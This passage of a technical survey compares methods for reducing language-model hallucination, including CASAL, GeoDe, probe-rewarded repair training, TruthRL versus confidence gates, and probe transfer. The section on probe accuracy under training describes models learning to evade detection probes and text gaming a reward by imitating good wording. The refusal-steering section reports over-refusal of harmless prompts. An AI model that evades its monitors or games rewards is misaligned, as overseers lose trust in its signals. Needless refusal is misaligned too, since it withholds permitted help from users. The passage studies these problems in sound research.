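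Becker and colleagues also tested the effect of unknown facts separately from that of refusals in the training data. They made three training sets with the same 302 refusals but different shares of known facts in the other answers. The model refused 214 of the 500 biographies when all those facts were known, 13 when half were known and 4 when none were. The answers also differed somewhat in length, but the gap in refusals is large enough to suggest that examples of refusal have little effect if the other answers teach the model to guess.

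## Training on the hidden signal itself

Abstention training usually relies on graded answers, but some recent methods use evidence from the model's hidden states. CASAL uses it to set a target for one layer, GeoDe uses it to choose and label the training questions, and *Features as Rewards* uses it to reward a model for correcting its own errors.

### CASAL: building the steering vector into a layer

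CASAL, a method from Meta, trains part of one layer to do much the same job as a steering vector, so no vector has to be added at run time. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) first sampled ten answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a question as known if at least seven answers were right and as unknown if at least seven were wrong, and dropped all other questions.

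They then recorded the hidden state h at the last token of each question, after layer 16 of 32. The vector v is the usual difference in means, unknown minus known. Each question gets its own target state:

- h + 4v if the question is unknown
- h − 4v if it is known

Next, they trained a copy of part of layer 16's MLP sublayer to bring the layer's output as close as possible to these targets. The loss is the squared distance, averaged separately over known and unknown questions. They then put the new weights back into the model. The training data contains no "I don't know" replies. The model produces them because it already tends to decline when its hidden state has moved far enough along v.

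The two targets lie in opposite directions, so the layer has to distinguish the two kinds of question from the state below it. Suppose that, given that state, a question is unknown with probability p, with the two kinds equally common overall. The output that minimizes the expected squared error is then

h + p·4v − (1 − p)·4v = h + 4(2p − 1)v.

The layer should move the state by 3.2v toward abstaining at p = 0.9, do nothing at p = 0.5, and move the state by 2.4v toward answering at p = 0.2. A perfectly trained layer would therefore combine a probe with a steering vector whose strength follows the probe's confidence. The real layer can only approximate this, because training changes so few of its weights. It would also push the model toward a confident wrong answer if the hidden state resembles that of a known question.

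This is CASAL's main advantage over constant steering. When Yang, Qiu and colleagues added vectors of the same kind to the latest layers at run time, accuracy on known questions dropped from about 90% to about 10%. CASAL kept most of that accuracy in the middle layers. The comparison somewhat overstates CASAL's advantage, since constant steering also works best in the middle layers.

CASAL also needs little computation and training data. The loss depends on one layer's output at one token, so this stage of training doesn't run the other layers or generate any text. It uses about one-thirtieth as much computation per token as training LoRA adapters. With 640 training questions, CASAL matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800.

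### The right answers that CASAL loses

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compare CASAL with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The test questions below come from parts of TriviaQA and PopQA not covered in training. They call the "Unknown answered" figure the hallucination rate.

| | TriviaQA: unknown answered | TriviaQA: known refused | TriviaQA: known right | PopQA: unknown answered | PopQA: known refused | PopQA: known right |
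|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% | 24.0% | 20.9% | 85.7% |
| Preference training | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 84.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% | 24.2% | 21.1% | 81.0% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |

CASAL has the lowest hallucination rate on both datasets, but its lead over reinforcement learning is less than one percentage point, within the reported uncertainty. It refuses fewer known TriviaQA questions than the other trained models. On PopQA, the methods are nearly equal, though supervised fine-tuning keeps slightly more correct answers. CASAL's clearer advantage is that it achieves these results with much less data and computation.

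CASAL's trade-off is better when the model knows fewer of the answers. Suppose the test sets have the same proportions of known and unknown questions as the full datasets. In the web part of TriviaQA, where 73% of the labeled questions are known, CASAL would prevent about 49 answers to unknown questions and lose about 42 right answers for every 1,000 questions. In PopQA, where only 26% are known, it would prevent about 375 and lose 18.

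On PopQA, accuracy on known questions fell by 6.8 points while refusals rose by only 0.9, so the counted refusals do not account for all of the lost correct answers. Either the trained model now gets some of these questions wrong, or it declines in words that the count misses.

The count is loose because it relies on a fixed list of phrases. A reply to an unknown question counts as a hallucination unless it contains one of them, even if the answer is right. The published list includes "difficult to" but not "unable to verify", which appears in several of the example abstentions from Yang, Qiu and colleagues. In another example, the trained model replies that it does "not have information" on Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, and then offers a possible match with the wrong dates. This reply counts as an abstention under the list. A reply can also count as both a refusal and a right answer. For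 the original model on known PopQA questions, the two rates add up to 109%, so at least 9% of its replies counted as both, and the refusal rates overstate how many right answers the model withheld.

The results also leave out questions for which four to six of the ten answers were right, where choosing between answering and abstaining is hardest. By the published counts, only about 7% of questions in TriviaQA, 5% in PopQA and 3% in EntityQA fall outside the two labeled groups. Including them would probably change the averages little, but a deployed model would still face them.

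CASAL's most striking reported result is that training on TriviaQA also cut hallucination on a different dataset, EntityQA, from 50.7% to 11.7%, with almost no change in accuracy on known questions. EntityQA is the set of questions about players, movies, cities and songs that Ferrando and colleagues built. The 50.7% baseline is doubtful. The original model's hallucination rate and accuracy on EntityQA, 50.74% and 95.82%, are identical to its figures on the web part of TriviaQA, and another table in the same paper puts its EntityQA accuracy at 88.59%. The most likely explanation is a copying error, which would leave the true size of the drop unknown. The abstract of the conference version doesn't resolve this because it gives only a general reduction of 30% to 40%.

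The trained models can still be compared with one another on EntityQA:

| | Unknown answered | Known refused | Known right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.1% | 29.8% | 80.8% |
| Preference training | 18.3% | 22.0% | 87.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 17.3% | 85.2% |
| CASAL | 11.7% | 13.8% | 95.8% |

If these figures are correct, CASAL transfers best, because it keeps far more right answers than reinforcement learning at a similar hallucination rate. The accuracy figure is also uncertain, since the other table gives 89.9% for CASAL on the same dataset.

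CASAL did little harm to other abilities. The share of GSM8K mathematics problems solved went from 77.5% to 77.0%, and the score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, stayed at 68%. The supervised version still solved 75.7% of GSM8K problems, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't inevitably cause the collapse that R-Tuning caused on those problems in other experiments. CASAL did more harm with images. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, it cut hallucination on questions about dishes from 72% to 33%, but refusals of known questions rose from 14% to 25%. Yang, Qiu and colleagues did not systematically test reasoning models or study long answers.

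### GeoDe: removing ambiguous training questions

CASAL samples ten answers to each question and drops the questions that prove ambiguous. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) find such questions with a probe instead. Their method, GeoDe, then fine-tunes on text in the usual way. They argue that noisy labels near the knowledge boundary teach the model to abstain at the wrong times.

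They asked the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions once each and trained a linear probe to predict from the last layer's hidden state whether the answer would be right. One version reads the state at the end of the question, the other at the end of the answer. For each remaining training question, they computed the signed distance from the probe's boundary,

d = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖,

and kept the 25% of questions farthest from zero in either direction. Where d was positive, the training target was the correct answer, and where it was negative, the target was "I don't know".

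Because ‖w‖ is the same for every question, ranking by distance is the same as ranking by the probe's confidence. Suppose w·h + b is 5 for the capital of France, −4 for the botanist's birth year, and 0.3 for a third question. The probe's probabilities of a right answer are then 99%, 2% and 57%. The first two questions are good candidates for the training set, and the third would probably drop out.

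An and colleagues measured reliability with one score that combines answering the questions the original model got right and abstaining on those it got wrong; 100 is perfect. They trained only on TriviaQA. With the probe at the end of the question, the scores were:

| Model and method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
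| Llama 3 8B, probe labels, no filter | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, probe labels, no filter | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

GeoDe scored highest in all eight comparisons, including the six on unseen datasets. The gains for Qwen were small on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and on SimpleQA. On SciQ, abstention improved but answering got worse.

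A combined score can hide a large loss of right answers, but a separate experiment with retrieved documents gives the accuracy and hallucination rates from which coverage and risk follow. Each prompt included a passage containing the answer:

| | Coverage | Risk | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 29% | 71% |
| R-Tuning | 73% | 16% | 61% |
| Probe labels, end of question | 80% | 16% | 67% |
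| GeoDe, end of question | 61% | 15% | 52% |
| Probe labels, end of answer | 67% | 18% | 55% |
| GeoDe, end of answer | 65% | 14% | 56% |

With the probe at the end of the question, filtering mostly made the model more cautious. For every 1,000 questions, it removed 38 wrong answers and 158 right ones. With the probe at the end of the answer, filtering reduced risk at nearly the same coverage and added a few right answers. When the prompts also contained misleading passages, this version again had a lower risk than the one without filtering (20% against 24%), at about 66% coverage.

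Filtering may also change the mix of known and unknown questions, which itself affects behavior. In an experiment with 20,000 training examples, An and colleagues found that a larger share of "I don't know" targets reduced both wrong and right answers. A filter that kept more unknown questions would have the same effect without making any label more accurate.

The evidence that ambiguous questions make poor training examples is stronger. With Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, training on the farthest quarter of questions gave a reliability score of 77.6, compared with 74.6 for the middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% lowered the score to 68.1, probably because too little data remained. Sampled answers can also be used to find ambiguous questions. A version of R-Tuning that kept only questions whose ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong scored 76.2 on TriviaQA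 and 60.0 on Natural Questions, where GeoDe scored 61.6. GeoDe mainly saves computation, because once the probe exists, each candidate question takes one pass through the model instead of ten generated answers.

An and colleagues also tested models on unanswerable questions. On Alcuna, which asks about synthetic entities, Qwen abstained 94.5% of the time after GeoDe and 78.2% after R-Tuning. Every question in these test sets called for abstention, so a model that always declined would have scored 100%.

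### Rewarding a model for repairing its claims

Withholding a long answer because some of its claims are unsupported also discards the supported ones. In the experiments in *Features as Rewards*, Gemma 3 12B made about 64 checkable claims per answer, of which 17 or 18 were unsupported. A gate that withheld the whole answer whenever it flagged a single claim would withhold almost every answer. Researchers at the company Goodfire instead trained the model to correct or retract individual claims.

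They used attention-based probes for four jobs:

- finding where each claim begins and ends
- estimating whether the claim is made up
- judging whether a correction fixes the error
- judging whether a retraction withdraws the right detail

The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched the web to check about five million claims in Gemma's answers to prompts that Obeso and colleagues had collected. It also graded Gemma's attempts to repair the unsupported claims.

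During reinforcement learning, Gemma writes a long answer and the detection probes flag suspect claims. In response to a separate prompt, Gemma then writes a short continuation that keeps, corrects or retracts one flagged claim. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the continuation, and the matching probe scores the copy's hidden states. That score becomes the reward if the continuation is readable and specific. The reward is capped at 0.65 for retractions and 0.95 for corrections, because retracting is easier to learn. A further adjustment steers the mix toward 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

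Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had checked every repair using web search.

In the finished system, the model generates 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim, the probes help select one, and the system inserts it into the answer before the model continues. Averaged over three runs, the results were:

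| | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model, no repairs inserted | 15.8 |
| Trained model, repairs inserted | 9.6 |
| Trained model, after crediting successful repairs | 7.4 |

In the last row, errors also include true claims that the model challenged. Of the 58% total reduction, only 10 percentage points come from the changed weights alone, 13 come from the repairs themselves, and 35 come from the effect of inserted repairs on the rest of the answer, since the model makes fewer false claims after a correction or retraction appears in its own text. The original model also benefits from this effect, and its errors fell by about 31% with the same probes and inserted repairs but no training. Supervised fine-tuning on the repair data reduced errors by 39% in a single run.

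A correction preserves more content than an abstention because it replaces only the false detail. If a biography gives the wrong birth year, a correction supplies the right year, a retraction removes only the year, and a refusal removes the whole biography. Inserting repairs reduced the claims per answer from about 64 to 59, but raised the number that Gemini did not judge unsupported from about 46 to 50. By contrast, Recall Rewrite halved the number of supported claims in biographies, though on a different model and test.

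However, correcting a claim is much harder than retracting it. The original Gemma succeeded in 15% of its attempts to correct an unsupported claim and 69% of its attempts to retract one. The trained model corrected 22% of the made-up claims that the probes caught, properly retracted another 36%, and mishandled the remaining 42%. The probes missed 44% of all made-up claims.

Training also made the model defer to the detection probes. In the runs with inserted repairs, the original Gemma left 29% to 44% of wrongly flagged true claims unchanged, while the trained model left almost none. This happened because the reward gave nothing for keeping a claim. Each answer contained about one of these false alarms, or roughly one for every three successful repairs.

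An inserted repair sometimes ruins an answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model first corrected a false detail, then wrongly disclaimed knowledge of the case and kept retracting what it wrote afterwards. About 3% of answers derailed this way. General abilities changed little, with GSM8K rising from 72.3% to 73.0% and MMLU falling from 69.2% to 67.2%.

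### Whether a probe stays accurate under training

A probe that predicts a model's errors well may stop doing so once the model is trained to improve its probe score. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever a linear probe on its hidden states flags a made-up claim. Training can reduce the penalty by making the claims more accurate, or by shifting the hidden state h against the probe's weight vector w while the text stays the same. If w·h + b is 3, the probe gives a probability of about 95%. If w has length 1, shifting h by 3 units against w lowers the probability to 50%. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that such a shift may have little effect on the text, since the directions that best reveal a property often affect behavior only weakly.

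In earlier studies of other behaviors, models trained against a probe sometimes learned to evade it, but not always. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalizing a probe's predictions reduced sycophancy. It also cites experiments by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning, while attention-based probes and probes that use the highest score over the tokens resisted evasion.

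GeoDe avoids the problem because its probe selects and labels the questions before fine-tuning begins, so the training never rewards a change in the probe's score. CASAL has no separate probe to evade, but it changes the hidden states directly. If the layer reached every target, the gap between the average known and unknown states would grow from v to 9v. Yang, Qiu and colleagues found that the two groups separated more clearly as hallucination fell. The loss directly rewards that separation, so it is weak evidence that the model has become better at recognizing what it knows. A gate fitted to the old hidden states would at least need a new threshold.

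In *Features as Rewards*, the probes that supply the reward read the frozen copy of the model, so changes to the trained model's hidden states can raise the reward only by changing its text. That text could still score well without being a better correction, for example by imitating the wording of good ones. The best check against this is Gemini's grading, in which the share of correctly flagged claims that the model fixed or properly retracted rose from 17% to 52% with one attempt per claim, so the training improved the repairs as well as their scores. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so its grading would miss any mistakes it shares with them.

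The Goodfire researchers then used the trained model's own hidden states, instead of the frozen copy's, to choose among 32 repairs. The success rates barely changed, at 22.9% against 22.7% for corrections and 32.4% against 32.7% for retractions, so a deployed system doesn't need to run the frozen copy as well. This doesn't show that the probes would remain accurate if training rewarded changes in those states, because this training never did. The researchers trained for only 360 steps and acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes with further training.

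Gemma's own written ratings of the repairs made a worse reward. When the researchers used them as the reward in an earlier version of the project, Gemma became more prone to hallucination. They did not repeat this expensive experiment with the final method.

A developer can also keep some probes out of the reward and use them only for detection. The Goodfire researchers did this with the probes that flag suspect claims, which worked almost as well after training. These probes detected 62% of the made-up claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's answers when the system did not insert repairs.

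## Coverage compared at the same answer rate

When a trained model and a gate answer the same share of questions (matched coverage), the trained model may have lower risk simply because training improved its answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the difference comes from better answers and how much from better choices about which answers to withhold.

### Splitting risk into its parts

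Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After abstention training, it withholds 300 answers, and some of its other answers change:

| Before training | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 530 | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong | 40 | 120 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 570 | 130 | 300 | 1,000 |

Training corrected 40 of the original 400 errors and withheld 240, but it also made 10 correct answers wrong. That leaves 400 − 40 − 240 + 10 = 130 errors in 700 answers, a risk of 18.6%.

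To get the general formula, divide each term by the number of answers given. Let c be the coverage, r₀ the starting error rate, g the net number of corrected answers (corrected minus broken) per answer given, and d the share of withheld questions that the model originally got wrong. Then

r = r₀/c − g − ((1 − c)/c) · d.

In the example, r₀/c is 57.1%, g is 4.3% and d is 80%, so the risk is 57.1% − 4.3% − 34.3%, or 18.6% when calculated from unrounded values. A gate that withheld answers equally well but left the remaining answers unchanged would have g = 0 and a risk of 22.9%.

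Two methods that start from the same model and answer the same share of questions have the same r₀/c. Any difference in risk must come from g, which measures better answers, or d, which measures better choices about what to withhold. The effect of d on risk is multiplied by (1 − c)/c, so one percentage point of d changes risk by four points at 20% coverage but by only about a tenth of a point at 90%.

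The formula scores each abstention by whether the original model answered correctly, because the trained model gives no answer to score when it abstains. If the original model got a question wrong, and the trained model learned the answer but still abstains, the abstention counts as good. The formula gives the right total risk, but d doesn't fully measure how well the trained model's abstentions match the gaps in its current knowledge.

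### What TruthRL gains over a gate

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model Qwen3 8B, each separately on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, without documents. When a trained model answered k test questions, they kept the gate's k most confident answers so that coverage was equal.

They first compared TruthRL, which rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, with gates on the untrained model. The gates used three different scores: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true, and semantic entropy, computed from the meanings of ten sampled answers. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

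| Method | Share of withheld questions originally answered wrong |
|---|---|
| Gate on token probability | 59.5% |
| Gate on the probability of "True" | 74.8% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |
| Gate on semantic entropy | 84.6% |

Withholding answers at random would give about 55%, the average starting error rate that the published figures imply. Token probability was therefore hardly better than chance. Comparing TruthRL with that gate alone would have made TruthRL look far better at deciding when to abstain. Semantic entropy came within 1.4 percentage points of TruthRL in all nine combinations and was slightly ahead in six.

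TruthRL still had a lower average risk than the semantic entropy gate, 26.9% against 31.3%. The difference came from better answers, since TruthRL's net gain g averaged 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues note a similar result from 2023, when Feng and colleagues reported that classifiers trained to reject difficult cases did better because they classified better, not because they were better at choosing which cases to reject.

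On PopQA with Qwen3 8B, the gate had a lower risk than TruthRL (28.5% compared with 31.5%), even without better answers. TruthRL answered only 20% of the questions, and its net gain was 1.2%. The questions it declined to answer were one point less likely than those the gate declined to be ones the model had got wrong, which raised TruthRL's risk by about four points at that coverage.

### Training for accuracy, then gating

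If TruthRL's advantage comes from its answers, ordinary training for accuracy might give a gated model the same advantage. Zhang and colleagues' method, TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), trains each model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then adds a gate. This reward encourages guessing, but the gate can withhold the guesses.

They compared TAPS with TruthRL at three abstention rewards, R-Tuning (fine-tuning on replies labeled sure or unsure) and UCPO (reinforcement learning with an adaptive value for abstaining). Each row below gives average risk at the coverage of the trained method named in it:

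| Trained method | Its own risk | Gate on original model, semantic entropy | Gate on original model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
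| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

With a probe, TAPS had an average risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than UCPO. Even the original model with a gate was better at abstaining than R-Tuning or UCPO.

Averaged over the three rewards, TAPS with a probe had a risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL, and its risk was lower in 17 of the 27 comparisons. These included all nine on Qwen3 8B, where the average difference was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TruthRL had the lower risk in 10 of 18 comparisons and by 0.3 points on average. On TriviaQA with Qwen 2.5, TruthRL's risk was lower at all three rewards, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. On PopQA with Llama, it was 2.9 points lower with a reward of 0 but 6.8 points higher with a reward of +0.5.

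The choice of gate can matter more than the choice between TruthRL and TAPS. On PopQA with Qwen 2.5, TruthRL with a reward of 0 had a risk of 29.1%. At the same coverage, TAPS had a risk of 23.4% with semantic entropy and 29.0% with the probe. On Natural Questions, the probe did better, with a risk of 38.6% compared with 43.3% for semantic entropy. A developer could compare both gates on held-out questions, though semantic entropy requires ten extra answers per question, while the probe requires almost no extra computation once fitted.

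The 1.5-point lead over TruthRL is weak evidence that TAPS is better. The 27 comparisons are not independent, because the three versions of TruthRL had similar coverage and were compared with the same accuracy-trained model in each setting. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much results vary across repeated training runs, and this variation can be large in reinforcement learning. On 300 outputs, the model that graded the answers agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Of its 27 mistakes, 25 failed to credit correct answers, so the true risks are probably lower than reported. These mistakes were about equally common for the original, accuracy-trained and TruthRL models, so they are unlikely to explain the ranking.

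The result does show that abstention training should be compared with a stronger baseline than the untrained model. All the tests used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and questions with short factual answers, so the ranking might differ for larger models, long answers or retrieved documents.

A smaller experiment also favors having a separate system, rather than the answering model, decide which answers to release. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 14B to abstain with four versions of reinforcement learning. They also trained a separate selector, a copy of the model with LoRA adapters, to judge whether a proposed answer is right. The selector then decided which of the original model's answers to release.

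On TriviaQA, one of the reinforcement learning versions had almost the same coverage as the selector, though not by design. It answered 31.0% of the questions with a risk of 25.7%, while the selector answered 30.9% with a risk of 14.5%. However, each reinforcement learning run used only 504 training questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

### Why the probe needs refitting

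Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It did not reliably improve the confidence scores. For Llama, AUROC often fell considerably for all three scores that need no graded answers, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The changes were mostly small for the two Qwen models.

With accuracy training, better answers usually outweighed worse confidence scores. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, fell in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and score. At matched coverage, accuracy training reduced risk in all 45 comparisons with the probe and in 36 of 45 with semantic entropy.

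Seven of the nine exceptions were on Natural Questions. The largest was for Qwen 2.5 at 14.7% coverage, where accuracy training raised the risk from 19.8% to 36.9% with semantic entropy but lowered it from 28.2% to 23.8% with the probe.

One likely cause is that training makes a model give the same answer more often when it is sampled repeatedly. If all ten samples agree, the entropy is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. When many answers tie at zero, a gate that should release only the safest 15% has to release a random subset of them, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it.

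The probe can adapt because the researchers fitted a new one after training. They had the accuracy-trained model answer the training questions again, graded those answers, and recorded the final-layer hidden state at the last token of each response. They fitted a linear probe on 80% of the questions to predict whether the answer was right, and used the rest to choose how strongly to limit the probe's weights. They kept the language model frozen during this step.

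The refitted probes had about the same AUROC as probes on the original models. Zhang and colleagues did not test the old probes on the trained models, so we don't know how much refitting helped. Refitting could help a lot, given how much LoRA training damaged Luo and colleagues' existing gate. The threshold also needs resetting, because the new scores may be higher or lower overall.

### Changing coverage after training

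With a gate, a medical service and a pub quiz app could use the same model, the first releasing only its most confident 30% of answers and the second releasing 90%. To set the threshold, a developer ranks held-out answers by confidence and picks the cutoff that releases the desired share. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), raising the confidence threshold from 0 to 0.71 smoothly lowered risk from 23.6% to 9.4%, and the system still answered 63.7% of the questions at the higher threshold.

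An abstention-trained model has a single coverage for a given set of questions, and retraining TruthRL with three different rewards barely changed it, except in one setting. In a wider test on Qwen 2.5, coverage stayed close to 100% when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Raising the abstention reward to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, even though the model should still answer at that reward whenever it has at least a 5% chance of being right. Further increases, up to 0, had little effect.

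This jump fits the way GRPO rescales rewards. In groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, the rescaling cancels out the size of the rewards, so even a small difference between them pushes the model strongly toward abstaining.

Adding a gate to an abstention-trained model can only lower coverage, because the model has no answer to release when it abstains. Zhang and colleagues tried this with TruthRL on Qwen3 8B, fitting a probe to the questions TruthRL answered. At low coverage, the combination matched and sometimes beat TAPS on Natural Questions and PopQA. TAPS did better near TruthRL's own coverage, and the two were about equal on TriviaQA. Combining abstention training with a gate may be worthwhile for a service that will always need low coverage.

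Telling a model how cautious to be requires no retraining, but small models follow such instructions poorly. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the required confidence was 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

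Without the line, some models abstained on a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stays the same. This happened on up to 40% of the questions for one model. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, they hardly responded to the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly.

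Training on several thresholds did not solve the problem for Terven and colleagues. When they raised the required confidence from 65% to 85% on TriviaQA, coverage fell by only 2.0 points for a version trained on three thresholds, but from about 41% to 21% for the selector.

An outside threshold can also produce an unexpected answer rate if a developer sets it as a probability rather than a share of answers. In the same experiment, a simpler gate used the original model's probability that its answer was right, adjusted to match actual accuracy. The gate let the model answer 40.2% of the questions when the required confidence was 65%, but only two of 2,000 when it was 85%. The developer can always loosen the threshold, but the score limits which combinations of coverage and risk are possible.

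Some evidence also favors training. Moon cites experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models that were each trained for a single error penalty did better than an outside threshold when the penalty was high. A developer who knows the error penalty in advance, and does not expect it to change, may have less need for adjustable coverage.

### Where steering would fall on the curve

Zhang and colleagues did not include steering, and no published study seems to compare it with a gate and a trained model on the same risk-coverage plot. Varying a steering vector's strength could trace a curve, as varying a threshold does, provided that strong steering doesn't garble the answers.

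The steering experiment by Kumaran and colleagues allows a rough comparison between steering and a confidence gate. When steered toward low confidence, Gemma 3 27B answered 33.5% of its multiple-choice questions and got 40.8% of those wrong. Without steering or an option to abstain, it got 44.9% wrong. The paper gives two AUROCs for the model's own confidence: 0.81 on the questions used to calibrate it and 0.62 in a later analysis. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, a gate that answered the same share of questions would get about 15% of them wrong with the higher AUROC and 34% with the lower one. Both error rates are lower than with steering, though the steering result is an average over eleven layers, and the best single layer might do better.

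Hasanov and colleagues found that steering beat several gates on some kinds of image question, but they did not compare the methods at the same coverage. They chose the gates' thresholds on validation questions, which for some tests came from a different dataset. A gate can do worse in such a comparison because its threshold is in the wrong place, even if its score ranks the questions well. Sadeghi and Becker matched the number of right answers lost, which is closer to a fair test, but they compared steering that uses a probe to steering that doesn't, not to a gate that withholds answers.

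*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) makes a direct comparison for refusing harmful requests, using the same detector either to switch on a steering vector or to trigger a fixed refusal. Both systems stopped attacks equally well. On harmless prompts easily mistaken for harmful ones, the steered system refused 46.3% and the fixed-refusal system 47.5%, while the model with neither intervention refused 32.5%. When the detector wrongly flagged a harmless prompt, the steered model still refused 94% of the time, so steering corrected very few of the detector's errors.

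## Whether the signal survives a change of data

Zhang and colleagues fitted and tested every gate and every trained model on the same dataset, so their results don't show how well either would work on other questions. Suppose a developer fits a gate on trivia questions, of which the model gets a third wrong, mostly about obscure subjects. Once the system is in use, it may face:

- a new dataset of the same task, such as short factual questions typed into a search engine
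- a new task, such as summarizing a report
- a new kind of error, such as a wrong birthplace for a celebrity instead of a wrong birth year for the botanist
- a new error rate, because the questions are easier

If only the error rate changes, the probe's AUROC stays the same, but the threshold is in the wrong place. The other changes can damage the ranking itself.

### New datasets and new tasks

Some of the worst results come from Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They fitted five detectors on RAGTruth, a set of replies based on supplied documents, in which people had marked every unsupported passage. The detectors ranged from a linear probe to ReDeEP, which estimates how far a model relies on its memory instead of the document. All five did about as well as guessing on SQuAD, which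 also supplies a text with each question.

The linear probe also failed to transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks (answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into text). Its AUROC was 0.45 to 0.56 on tasks it had not been trained on, but it was only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it had been trained on, so its performance could not drop much.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* reports a similar failure for Gemma 3 12B when probes were trained on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams) and used to score answers from the third.

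*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) trained classifiers on individual neurons in five models, using six domains: trivia, legal holdings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgments and vulnerable code. The domains differ in task as well as subject. A classifier trained on one domain often misses errors in another, which isn't surprising, since errors such as an invented date and a wrong sentiment label have little in common.

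The same kind of classifier does better when the task stays the same. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a classifier trained on TriviaQA with Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.72 on Natural Questions and 0.87 on BioASQ's biomedical questions, the latter higher than on TriviaQA itself. The circuit policy and, apparently, CASAL also kept working on new question sets, and the token-level probes even worked on mathematics.

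*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) trains probes only on TriviaQA and tests them on HaluEval and PopQA, using just the questions from each set. *TriLens* (2026) converts each layer's hidden state into token probabilities and gives the probe their entropies instead of the raw state. It trains the probe on one of four benchmarks and tests it on the others.

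Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, had a second model, the observer, read the passage, the question and the finished reply. Their linear probe reads the observer's hidden states, so it can check replies from a commercial model whose activations are unavailable. They trained the probe on RAGTruth and tested it on HaluEval.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested transfer among five datasets, including common misconceptions, science exams and fact-checking.

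| Detector and change of data | AUROC on familiar data | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues, five detectors, RAGTruth to SQuAD | 0.70–0.80 | 0.48–0.55 |
| *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, two datasets to a third | 0.52–0.88 (other models) | 0.52–0.63 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi, one domain to another | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Cho and colleagues, one dataset to another | 0.80–0.97 (misconceptions) | 0.39–0.66 |
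| Bhandari and colleagues, TriviaQA to HaluEval | 0.69–0.76 | 0.68–0.74 |
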